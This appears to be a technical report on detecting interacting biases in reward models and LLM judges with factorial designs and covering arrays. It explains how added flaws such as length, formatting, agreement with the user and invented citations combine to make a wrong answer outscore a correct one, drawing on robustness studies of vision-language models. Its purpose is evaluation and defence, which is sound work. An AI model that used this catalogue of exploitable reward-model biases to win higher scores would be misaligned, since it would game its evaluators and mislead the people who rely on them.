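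The same rule pairs length × agreement with formatting × error, and length × error with formatting × agreement. Each interaction that could show a feature masking an error is therefore aliased with an interaction between the other two features, so the design is poor for finding masking. It is still good for estimating main effects, which are aliased only with three-way interactions. In the example, it gives the correct length effect of 0.5 points.

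A tester who has already run the eight cells can run the other eight to separate all the two-feature interactions. Another option is to run 11 cells: the base answer, the four single features and the six pairs. Each interaction then has its own two-by-two table, with the other features absent. But each estimate uses only four of the cells, so if the responses are unrelated, this design needs 2.75 times as many responses in total as the full 16-cell design for the same precision.

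With five features, half of the full design is a much better choice. If the fifth feature is present exactly when the product of the other four codes is +1, 16 cells are enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions. Each pairwise interaction is aliased only with a three-way interaction, so the results are reliable if the three-way interactions are small. Covering arrays, a method from software testing, need even fewer cells but are not designed to estimate interactions.

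Cutting an experiment on responses from 16 cells to eight is rarely worth it. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for two rewrites each of roughly 25,000 film reviews, so the text is cheap and the main saving is in human checking. Wang and colleagues had a better reason to use the D = ABC design, because each cell required them to retrain a reward model and train six policies against it.

### How often interactions occur

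Fractional designs depend on the expectation that most interactions are small. Li examined this in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments for an MIT thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, and published the analysis as an article with Sudarsanam and Frey in 2006. About 40% of main effects were active (distinguishable from noise), compared with about 11% of two-factor interactions. Interactions were more common when both factors had active main effects.

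The 11% probably does not apply to reward models. Whether an effect counts as active depends on the noise and the sample size as well as on the system. With enough prompts, even an interaction of 0.01 points will be statistically significant. Testers also tend to choose features already known to change scores. If the pattern in Li's data holds for reward models, such features should interact more often than average.

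The evidence from learned models suggests that interactions are not rare, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Headers and lists interacted in Wang and colleagues' small reward model, and the strongest pairs of persuasion techniques interacted in Hwang and colleagues' test of an LLM judge. Reber and colleagues cite work on text classifiers in which many features affected the output only in combination with others.

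They also found that a feature's effect on a reward model can differ substantially between responses that originally had the feature and responses that didn't. If double rewriting works as intended, the effect must depend on something else in the prompt or the response, though the comparison doesn't identify what.

To estimate a rate for reward models, researchers would need to choose the features in advance, decide how many points an interaction must reach to count, and report every pair, including those where they find no interaction. Until then, Li's figure is a reason not to expect every pair of features to interact, but it doesn't justify leaving out the cells needed to test a particular pair.

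## Pairwise coverage in software testing and how it would apply to reward models

A factorial experiment measures how strongly features interact, but software testers usually want to know only whether any combination of settings makes a program fail. Many use pairwise coverage, which requires that, for every two settings, each combination of their values appear in at least one test. Six tests can achieve this for ten features that are each present or absent. The method is harder to use on a reward model because a combination of flaws may change the verdict on some prompts but not others, and several small biases can add up to a wrong verdict that no single pair explains.

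### Faults that need two settings at once

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Suppose a tester lowers the pressure below 10 while the volume stays at 200, then raises the volume above 300 while the pressure stays at 50. Both tests pass because neither reaches the faulty line of code.

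Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) investigated how common such faults are in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analyzing 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system for scientific data and counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure. The table combines their results with those of similar studies, as compiled in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. Each column gives the percentage of failures that need at most the number of conditions in its heading.

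| System | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

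Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this pattern the interaction rule: most failures come from one factor or two together, and progressively fewer come from three or more. Even so, tests that cover only pairs could miss between 3% and 47% of the failures in the table.

The percentages are uncertain. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions were necessary, so the researchers may have overcounted. Researchers had planted the faults in the collision-avoidance program. Jeff Lei, interviewed in Dr. Dobb's *Conversations*, also pointed out that the NIST study was retrospective. It covers faults that people had already found, and faults that need rarer combinations are more likely to remain undiscovered.

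The rule may hold because programs rarely check many variables at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* examines 7,685 branching conditions, which determine which code runs next, in aircraft software. About 74% depend on one variable and 94% on at most two. Most systems in the table had more complex failures than this, perhaps because testing and use remove the simplest faults first. However, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found no clear sign that failures in released products were harder to trigger than those during development.

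### Covering arrays

A test suite has t-way coverage if, for every set of t factors, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. Pairwise coverage is the case where t is 2. A covering array is a table, with one test per row, that achieves t-way coverage in few rows.

Suppose a tester has a wrong answer and can add any of four flaws to it: extra length, unnecessary formatting, agreement with the user and an invented citation. The table lists the flaws in that order, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

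| One flaw at a time | Covering array |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1000 | 0111 |
| 0100 | 1011 |
| 0010 | 1101 |
| 0001 | 1110 |

Four flaws form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 24 combinations to cover. The one-at-a-time suite covers 18 of them and misses the six in which both flaws are present. The covering array covers all 24 with the same number of tests, because each flawed response has three flaws.

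Ten flaws have 1,024 combinations and 45 pairs, with 180 combinations of two values. These six rows cover all 180:

| Test | Ten flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0000000000 |
| 2 | 1111110000 |
| 3 | 1110001110 |
| 4 | 1001101101 |
| 5 | 0101011011 |
| 6 | 0010110111 |

The first of the six responses in this array has no flaws, and each flaw appears in three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three responses from five, so up to ten flaws can each have their own set. Any two of these sets overlap, so every two flaws occur together in at least one response. The sets also differ, so each flaw occurs in at least one response without the other, and the first response has neither.

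Pairwise testing saves even more tests on larger problems. The next table includes array sizes from *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (Sanchez, 2016), which compares the output of several tools.

| Factors | Possible combinations | Tests for pairwise coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on/off | 8 | 4 |
| 4 on/off | 16 | 5 |
| 10 on/off | 1,024 | 6 |
| 100 on/off | About 10³⁰ | 10 |
| 13 with three values each | 1,594,323 | 15 |
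| 20 with ten values each | 10²⁰ | 180 |

The first three rows give the smallest possible arrays, and the other rows give the smallest in the comparison. Tools don't always find arrays this small. For 100 on/off factors, the tools Sanchez compares produced arrays of 10 to 16 tests.

The number of tests in a t-way array grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, for n factors with v values each. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, but adding values or covering larger combinations requires many more. One published array covers every three-way combination of ten on/off factors in 13 tests. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that combinatorial suites can find nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

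### Impossible combinations

Some combinations are impossible. A word processor can't make the same text both subscript and superscript, for example. Testers record these restrictions as constraints, and the software that builds the array searches only among valid tests.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One browser can't use the local network under Linux, which rules out two of the 36 combinations, one for each database. Nine tests chosen from the remaining 34 cover every valid pair of values.

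Deleting an invalid row from a finished array can also remove valid pairs that no other row covers. Suppose the formatting flaw consists of several headings and a long list, which can't fit in a one-sentence answer. The row 0111, a short response with formatting, agreement and a citation, is then impossible. But no other row has a short response that agrees with the user or a short response with a citation, and both of those pairs are possible. Replacing 0111 with 0011, the same combination without the formatting, restores them, so five tests still cover every valid pair.

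Testers can sometimes remove a constraint by changing the flaw. If they replace a list with a single bold phrase, which fits in a short answer, all four combinations of length and formatting become possible, but the test then measures the effect of a bold phrase instead of a list. The example about Mount Everest and trekking in Nepal separated agreement from error in a similar way.

### From programs to reward models

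Slides from NIST (2016) contrast software tests with classical experiments. The result of an experiment is usually a continuous measurement that interactions raise or lower. A software test instead passes or fails, and interactions change the path the program takes. A reward model produces a continuous score, as in an experiment, but its ranking of a pair of responses is either right or wrong.

Testing with a covering array assumes that a faulty combination causes a failure in every test that contains it, so one test per combination is enough. In a reward model, the effect of a combination can vary with the prompt and the wording. If two flaws together reverse the verdict on 10% of prompts, a test on one prompt has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and a tester needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance. With ten flaws, the six-row array then requires 174 versions of wrong answers, one per row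 for each prompt. Testing all 1,024 combinations on the same prompts would require 29,696 versions.

It is also unclear whether the interaction rule applies to reward models. The explanation based on branching conditions doesn't carry over, because a reward model doesn't judge answers by checking one or two variables at a time. Suppose ten biases each add 0.2 points to a wrong answer that starts 1.0 point behind the correct one (invented figures). If the biases add up without interacting, any four leave the correct answer ahead, five produce a tie, and six are needed to put the wrong answer ahead.

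The six-row array would find this failure because each of its flawed responses has exactly six flaws, which has little to do with covering pairs. A tester could also achieve pairwise coverage with 45 responses that each contain a different pair of flaws, and the reward model would rank all 45 correctly. Two suites with the same coverage can therefore give opposite results, depending on how many flaws they put in each response.

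Packing six flaws into a response also makes it less realistic. A policy might often write long, formatted responses that agree with the user, but almost never ones that also contain typos and an invented citation. Sanchez criticizes pairwise testing for treating all pairs as equally important, so risky combinations may get too little attention. A tester can run extra tests of common combinations, or use a tool such as Microsoft's PICT, which lets the tester give some values more weight.

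Treating a factor as on or off also assumes that all values within each setting behave alike. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo make this assumption when they suggest dividing a continuous variable into classes and testing one value from each. It may be false for response length. If the bonus for length flattens after about 100 tokens, responses of 80 and 500 tokens could interact differently with formatting, even though both count as long. Testing three lengths would be safer but would require a larger array.

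Software testers often struggle to work out what a program should have produced for an unusual combination of inputs. This problem is less serious for reward models when the flaws are added to a wrong answer, because the correct answer should still score higher however many flaws are added.

### Which flaws caused the failure?

If the response 0111 beats the correct answer, the cause could be any one of its three flaws, any pair of them, or all three together. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* describes the usual first step, which is to list the combinations that occur in failing tests and cross out those that also occur in passing ones. Suppose formatting and agreement cause a failure whenever they occur together. Then responses 0111 and 1110 fail, while 1011 and 1101 pass. The two passes rule out every pair of flaws except formatting with agreement.

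This works because the array is small and only one pair is at fault. If length causes failures both with formatting and with agreement, all three long responses fail, just as they would if length alone were responsible. A test with only the length flaw would distinguish the two cases. With ten flaws, the six-row array can't always identify even one faulty pair. Each possible pattern of failures fits three of the 45 pairs, so the tester needs more tests to choose between them.

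Locating arrays and detecting arrays include extra rows so that the tester can work out which combinations are at fault from which tests fail. In a locating array, different sets of faulty combinations, up to a stated number, produce different patterns of failing tests. A detecting array makes the faults easier to find because every harmless combination occurs in at least one test without any of the faulty ones. The tester can cross out every combination that appears in a passing test, and only the faulty ones remain. For pairs in which both flaws are present, the five-row array has this property as long as only one pair is faulty.

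Both kinds of array work only if a faulty combination fails every time it is tested. If formatting and agreement together reverse the verdict on only some prompts, one passing test doesn't prove that the pair is harmless. A tester would have to compare failure rates over many prompts instead of ruling out a combination after one passing test.

Adaptive testing chooses each test based on earlier results. For example, if a reward model misjudges a response with six flaws, the tester can try six new versions, each with a different flaw removed. If a single pair of flaws causes the error, the model will correctly judge only the two versions missing a flaw from that pair, so the six tests identify it.

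Additive biases can defeat tests that remove one flaw at a time. Suppose six flaws each add 0.3 points and the original margin is 1.0. With all six, the margin is −0.8, and removing any one only raises it to −0.5. Every test still fails, so no single flaw appears responsible. If the tester keeps removing flaws, the verdict becomes correct when three are left, so any four of the six are enough to cause a failure. A software tester would count 15 four-way faults, although the reward model has only six additive biases.

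*Practical Combinatorial Testing* warns that test results usually leave many candidates for a fault, and that narrowing them down takes substantial further testing. It recommends ordinary debugging when the source code is available. Developers of a reward model have its code and weights, but the weights contain no readable rule for treating formatting, so the developers are in much the same position as a software tester without the source code.

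### When one flaw hides another

A covering array can include a faulty pair without any of its tests failing. Suppose formatting and agreement each add 0.3 points to a wrong answer's score, and combining them adds another 0.6. The total of 1.2 points is enough to overturn a correct answer's lead of 1.0. But suppose the reward model also subtracts 0.5 points for extra length and 0.5 for an invented citation. Either penalty reduces the total to 0.7, so a test that combines the faulty pair with either feature would pass. Such penalties are plausible, since four of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested seemed to penalize length, and the typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalized fake citations.

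| Flaws added to the wrong answer | Margin predicted from single tests | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Formatting, agreement, citation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Length, agreement, citation | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Length, formatting, citation | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Length, formatting, agreement | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Every actual margin is positive, so all five tests pass, as do all four single-flaw tests. Each response that combines formatting with agreement also has a flaw that the model penalizes, and the penalty hides the failure. A response with only formatting and agreement would have a margin of −0.2, but the array doesn't include one.

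The recorded margins still reveal the interaction. Two responses score 0.6 points higher than the single-flaw tests predict, and the only two flaws they share are formatting and agreement. The tester can then run that pair of flaws on its own and find the wrong verdict. This requires nine versions of the wrong answer instead of five, because the predictions come from the single-flaw tests.

Interactions can also cancel out. If length and formatting amplify each other by 0.4 while length and agreement saturate by 0.4, a response with all three flaws matches its predicted margin exactly. In the five-row array, the other two long responses would differ from their predictions by 0.4 in opposite directions. With more flaws and relatively fewer rows, the interactions are harder to separate, and a factorial design measures them better.

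### Comparisons with random and hand-written tests

Software studies disagree about whether covering arrays find more faults than random tests, as Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) also noted. In *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei list four earlier studies that found an advantage and three that found little or none. They then compared the two methods on a network simulator with 14 settings, counting how many configurations led to deadlock, in which parts of the network wait for each other indefinitely. The ranges below cover simulations of five lengths.

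| Coverage | Number of tests | Deadlocks found by covering array | Average found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 28 | 0 | 0.25–0.75 |
| Three-way | 161 | 2–3 | 3 |
| Four-way | 752 | 14 | 10.1–13.3 |

Random tests did slightly better than the pairwise array, and the four-way array did better than random tests. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between the three-way array and random tests was not. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that random tests beat the pairwise array because they happened to cover more combinations of four and five settings. An array that covers pairs in as few tests as possible can cover fewer of these larger combinations.

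Their results also explain why random tests compete well when each factor is either on or off. For ten such factors, their tool produced an array of ten tests, and ten random tests covered 94% of the same combinations on average. The random suite needed 18 tests to reach full coverage. The gap is wider against the smallest possible array, which has six tests, because six random tests would cover about 82% on average.

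Qin and colleagues generated 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. Random tests can also achieve high coverage, so a suite doesn't have to come from a covering array.

Comparisons with hand-written tests are mixed as well. Charbachi, Eklund and Enoiu (2017), in *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing*, used 45 programs that control trains. They made 1,597 faulty copies by introducing small changes, then checked how many each suite detected. The engineers' tests detected an average of 88.9%, compared with 81.6% for pairwise tests. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.67), and the pairwise tests did at least as well on 64% of the programs. But the lowest detection rate for pairwise tests on any program was 12.8%, compared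 with 44.4% for the engineers' tests.

The pairwise suites were also larger on average, with 21 tests to the engineers' 13. Experienced engineers knew which values mattered and wrote tests that held an input steady for some time, which was necessary to detect some faults. Sanchez describes a case more favorable to pairwise testing, in which 19 pairwise tests found the same ten defects as 1,090 tests based on a specialist's intuition. The benefit of pairwise testing evidently depends on the quality of the tests it replaces. A reward-model tester who has read many of a policy's responses may likewise know which flaws tend to occur together.

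The comparison with random tests matters more for reward models, because a tester needs many prompts anyway. Repeating the same six rows on 29 prompts would always combine a given pair of flaws with the same other flaws, so a penalty that hides the pair on one prompt could hide it on all of them. Choosing new combinations at random for each prompt avoids this. Five random combinations per prompt make 145 in total, which would almost certainly cover every pair and every three-way combination of ten flaws. Adding the correct answer, the plain wrong answer and the ten single-flaw versions brings the total to 17 scores per prompt, or 493 overall. These extra scores let the tester predict the margin for each combined response and compare it with the actual one. With only four flaws, the tester can run all 16 combinations on every prompt.

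## Whether pairwise suites find what single tests miss in learned models

The comparisons of covering arrays with random and hand-written tests come from ordinary software. The largest comparison on learned models is *M3-Test*, in which Wan and Wang tested visual question-answering models rather than reward models. Joint tests revealed many failures that single tests had missed. But 25 tests chosen for pairwise coverage found only about half of the affected questions, which was less than 25 tests at maximum strength found.

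### Forty single and 400 joint tests per question

Wan and Wang took 1,500 questions from three public datasets. They altered each question's picture in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and its wording in five (typos, neighboring-key errors, characters misread as in a bad scan, spacing and punctuation, and letter case). They applied each alteration at four strengths, giving 20 altered pictures, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations per question. Four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters answered every version, producing about 2.6 million responses, which a language model graded as right or wrong.

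Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single alterations, but got 155 of them (28.7%) wrong under at least one combination of alterations. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 170 of 658 (25.8%). The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions, so an average over all tests would have looked nearly perfect. On one question, Qwen2.5-VL still answered "Black" under either slight blur or a few scanning errors, but answered "Brown" under both together.

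The 40 single tests still found most of the questions on which a model failed any test, 77% for Qwen2.5-VL and 74% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL answered 1,072 questions correctly in their original form. It failed at least one single test on 532 of them and failed only joint tests on another 155.

### What a pairwise array finds in 25 tests

Because 400 tests per question is a lot, Wan and Wang compared several orders for running them and counted how many of the affected questions each order found within 25 tests. For the pairwise order, they used four factors: the kind and strength of the picture alteration, and the kind and strength of the wording alteration. Pairwise coverage takes at least 25 tests, because the kinds of picture and wording alteration alone form 25 pairs. They averaged the results over 64 arrays.

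| Order of tests | BLIP-2 (%) | LLaVA (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46 | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array | 51 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest alterations first | 61 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Learned from the other three models | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

Pairwise arrays did better than random selection but worse than the other two orders. A 25-row array combines each picture alteration with each wording alteration only once, at one of 16 possible pairs of strengths. That one test would be enough if blur and scanning errors together caused a failure at every pair of strengths, but in the "Black" and "Brown" example they did so at only four of the 16. Only the full set of 400 tests is guaranteed to find a failure that depends on all four factors.

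The array also spreads its 25 tests evenly over the strengths, so at most four use the maximum strength for both the picture and the wording. The strongest-first order starts with all 25 combinations that do, and failures were more common among them.

The arrays' lead over random selection may be partly an artifact of how Wan and Wang replaced duplicate tests. Weak alterations often leave a short question unchanged, and they skipped the resulting duplicates. They replaced them with the strongest combinations not yet tested, so some of the array's 25 tests come from the strongest-first order.

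Pairwise coverage also depends on how the tester defines the factors. If each altered picture is a value of one factor and each altered wording a value of another, the two factors have 20 values each, and pairwise coverage requires all 400 tests. Similarly, in reward-model testing, an array that treats extra text and formatting as either present or absent tests only one amount of each, and could miss a failure that needs a different amount of either.

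Testing only the strongest combinations also misses failures. Of the questions on which each model passed every single-alteration test and all 25 of the strongest combinations, Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one other combination on 14.1% and Qwen3-VL on 11.4%. A stronger alteration does not always include the weaker one, because typos can fall on different letters at each strength.

The learned order ranks combinations by how often they caused failures in the other three models, on different pictures. After ten tests, it found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. Each Qwen model's ranking used results from the other Qwen model, which may have helped. For BLIP-2, the gain over strongest-first was too small to distinguish from noise. Collecting the results used for the ranking took over 300,000 queries, so the method suits testers who already have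 such results and evaluate one model after another.

### The number of tests and variation between runs

The number of tests clearly affects the result, which gives some support to the objection that 400 further tests will turn up failures whatever they contain. When Wan and Wang kept only three kinds of alteration for pictures and three for wording, leaving 144 combinations, the average share of affected questions fell from the original 26 to 29% range to 16.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15.1% for Qwen3-VL.

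Qwen2.5-VL's joint-test failures cluster in a minority of questions. It failed 0.51% of joint tests. If those failures were independent, about 87% of questions would fail at least one of 400 tests, but only 28.7% did, with about seven failures per affected question. Wan and Wang also fitted a model with independent failures to the observed share of affected questions. It predicts that 4.6% of questions would fail more than once, but 21.9% did.

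Each of these failures depends on the combination, because the same altered picture and the same altered wording passed separately. But the study can't show whether a tester needed combinations to find the fragile questions. A question that passed 40 single tests might fail some of the next 400, for example with new typos and an unaltered picture. Wan and Wang did not test this.

Another objection is that a model may answer the same input differently across runs. Wan and Wang had the models choose the most likely word at each step, which should make answers nearly repeatable. They then reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models and an equal number of passing combinations from the same questions.

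| Result of the second run | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that failed again | 998 of 1,111 (89.8%) | 993 of 1,098 (90.4%) |
| Passes that became failures | 3 of 1,111 (0.3%) | 7 of 1,098 (0.6%) |
| Affected questions with a repeated failure | 151 of 155 | 161 of 170 |

This shows that most of the recorded failures are repeatable. A complete second run might still find a different share of affected questions, because Wan and Wang re-ran none of the questions that had passed every test. If each test had even a 0.01% chance of changing from a pass to a failure, running 400 tests per question would add a failure to about 4% of those questions. The second run also used the same altered letters, so it doesn't show how often blur would cause a failure with different typos.

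Grading errors are a smaller concern. The researchers reviewed 71 failures from questions with only one failing combination, where a single grading mistake would change the count. They upheld 57 to 63 of these failures, depending on how they treated disputes over synonyms and format.

### Joint failures that single effects predict

*VLTest* uses output scores from four older vision-language models to separate additive failures from interactions, which isn't possible with Wan and Wang's verdicts. It examines 84,768 joint failures in which the altered picture and the altered text each passed alone. Adding the two single effects to the original margin predicted 83.5% of these failures, and the other 16.5% were interactions. The share of interactions ranged from 13.8% to 22.6% across models and tasks.

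A tester who had recorded margins could therefore have predicted about five in six of these failures without a joint test. In the median case, the joint margin was 0.12 higher (in log-probability units) than the sum of the single effects predicted, so the sum tended to overstate the damage. The sum probably also predicts failures that never happen, but *VLTest* does not count those because it classifies only inputs that did fail.

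The study also found that in 8.3% of suspected joint failures, the problem was in the test input, because the two alterations together had changed the correct answer, although neither did so alone. In a reward-model test, checking only single-edit versions of a response could miss the same problem.

Pairwise results may also predict the effects of larger combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision models and one text classifier. Three alterations at five strengths each give 15 single tests, 75 pair tests and 125 triple tests. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the single and pair results to predict accuracy under the triples. They report an overall error below 7% and 60 to 80% fewer model runs, although the error reached 10.9 points for the most severe triples on one task.

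This is encouraging for a tester who wants average accuracy and can test every pair at every strength, which takes far more tests than a covering array includes. Arif and colleagues also used some real triple results to choose the forest's settings. Average accuracy can hide failures on individual questions, as it did in *M3-Test*, so a good prediction of the average doesn't identify the inputs that will fail.

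### Six orders of four answer options

Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, used a covering array to test a language model on multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, but a sequence covering array needs only six of them to put any three options in every possible order relative to each other. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, questions from eight subjects in the MMLU exam benchmark and counted a question as failed if any of the six reorderings changed the original answer.

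The share of failed questions ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. A further test on four subjects used all 23 alternatives to the original order. Of the failed questions that this full set found, the six orders found 78% in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not compare the array with six randomly chosen orders, so these detection rates don't show that it does better than chance. Six orders drawn at random from the 23 would find, on average, 88% of the questions whose answers change under six of the 23 orders, and 62% of those whose answers change under three.

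Some of the failures may also be noise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did not always give the same answer when the options were in the same order. The researchers suggest repeating each test in future but report no repeat-run figures. The study also varies only the order of the options, so it doesn't show how two different flaws combine. The method would transfer most directly to an LLM judge that ranks four responses at once, since the tester could reorder the responses in the same way.

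### Missing pairs in training and test data

Testers can also measure which combinations an existing data set contains. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, give an example test set that contains 19 of the 24 pairs of values for four on/off factors, a pairwise coverage of 79%. The same count on the preference data used to train a reward model would show whether the data included, for instance, a long response with a hedge.

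In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) checked whether missing pairs predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and its region in another network's simplified map of the images. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its feature values also occurred in the upright images.

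| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images (%) | Accuracy on uncovered images (%) | Uncovered images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96 | 81 | 161 |
| 30° | 76 | 51 | 375 |
| 45° | 49 | 18 | 1,683 |
| 90° | 21 | 9 | 3,152 |

Images with feature-value pairs missing from the training data were harder at every angle. But a pair can be missing simply because one of its values never occurred in training, so this doesn't prove that combinations cause the errors. The result also depends on the choice of features. When Cody and colleagues left out the map region, they found no relation between coverage and error.

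Further training on only the uncovered images did not improve the network's accuracy on rotated digits, and mixing uncovered images into a random sample made learning less efficient. If preference data behaved the same way, a list of missing pairs would help a developer decide what to test but would be a poor guide to what to add to the training set.

### The search for a reward-model suite

A limited search of research papers found no test suite for reward models or LLM judges that claims pairwise coverage of failure categories, though one may exist elsewhere. Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of only two earlier uses of combinatorial testing on language models, one with synonyms in sentences and one with medical prompts, and neither tested a judge. NIST and Virginia Tech run a project on combinatorial testing, described in NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. The project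 includes a tool for measuring data coverage, but its examples concern systems such as self-driving cars.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports "cross-bias interactions", which are the effects of correcting one of a judge's biases on another. For example, swapping the order of the candidates, a remedy for position bias, changed style bias by at most 0.06 and had a small to moderate effect on verbosity bias. These results don't show how judges score responses with two flaws. The multimodal benchmark by Lee and colleagues includes one joint test but doesn't cover every pair of its changes.

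### The cost of testing ten flaws

Suppose a tester has 200 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and can add any of ten flaws to the wrong one. Under the same assumptions as in the agreement and length example, this setup gives an 80% chance of detecting an average interaction of 0.2 points. The table assumes a person spends two minutes checking each version of the wrong answer. The scores include one for the correct answer to each prompt.

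| Strategy | Versions of the wrong answer per prompt | Reward-model scores | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tests with recorded margins | 11 | 2,400 | 73 |
| Six-row covering array | 6 | 1,400 | 40 |
| All 45 two-by-two experiments | 56 | 11,400 | 373 |
| Single tests plus five suspected pairs | 16 | 3,400 | 107 |

If the flaws' effects are additive, the single-test results predict the margin for any of the 1,023 possible sets of flaws. Single tests would miss every failure that depends on an interaction. Judging by the evidence from *VLTest*, these might be a minority of joint failures, but nobody has measured their share in a reward model.

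The covering array requires the least testing. If a pair of flaws reverses the verdict on 1.5% of prompts, 200 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, as long as no other flaw in the same response hides it. But the array doesn't measure the ten single effects, so the tester can't tell an interaction from several small biases that add up. Its pass rate also doesn't estimate how often the reward model fails in use, because the array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), which selects test images for an object detector in this way, also warns that pass/fail statistics from combinatorial selections can contain errors.

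Running all 45 two-by-two experiments identifies the pairs that interact. The experiments can share the plain wrong answer and the ten single-flaw versions, so they need 56 versions per prompt instead of 180. With 45 tests at the 5% level, a tester should expect about two false alarms even if no flaws interact. Applying a Bonferroni correction while keeping the same chance of detection takes about 420 prompts, 24,000 scores and 780 hours of checking. These experiments still can't detect an interaction that occurs only when three flaws are present together.

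Adding five suspected pairs to the single tests takes much less testing, but it works only if the tester suspects the right pairs. Good candidates are pairs that often occur together in the policy's responses or whose predicted margin is close to zero. The tester could also choose pairs that caused failures in earlier reward models, as in Wan and Wang's learned order. That may work less well here, because the same feature or pair can have opposite effects in different reward models.

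With the same number of responses, the tester could replace the five suspected pairs with five random combinations of flaws, chosen afresh for each prompt. Each of the 45 pairs would appear in about 250 of the 1,000 combined responses. The estimates would be noisier, because every response would contain other flaws as well, but the tester wouldn't have to guess which pairs matter.

In all of these plans, checking the text is likely to take more work than scoring it. Wang and colleagues scored about 74,000 versions of responses to measure the interaction between headers and lists, several times as many as the 45 experiments need. If the tester builds the flaws from fixed passages instead of having a language model rewrite each answer, the combined versions need less checking. For all 45 experiments, checking every plain and single-flaw version but only a tenth of the 9,000 two-flaw versions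 would take about 103 hours, roughly as long as checking every version for five suspected pairs.
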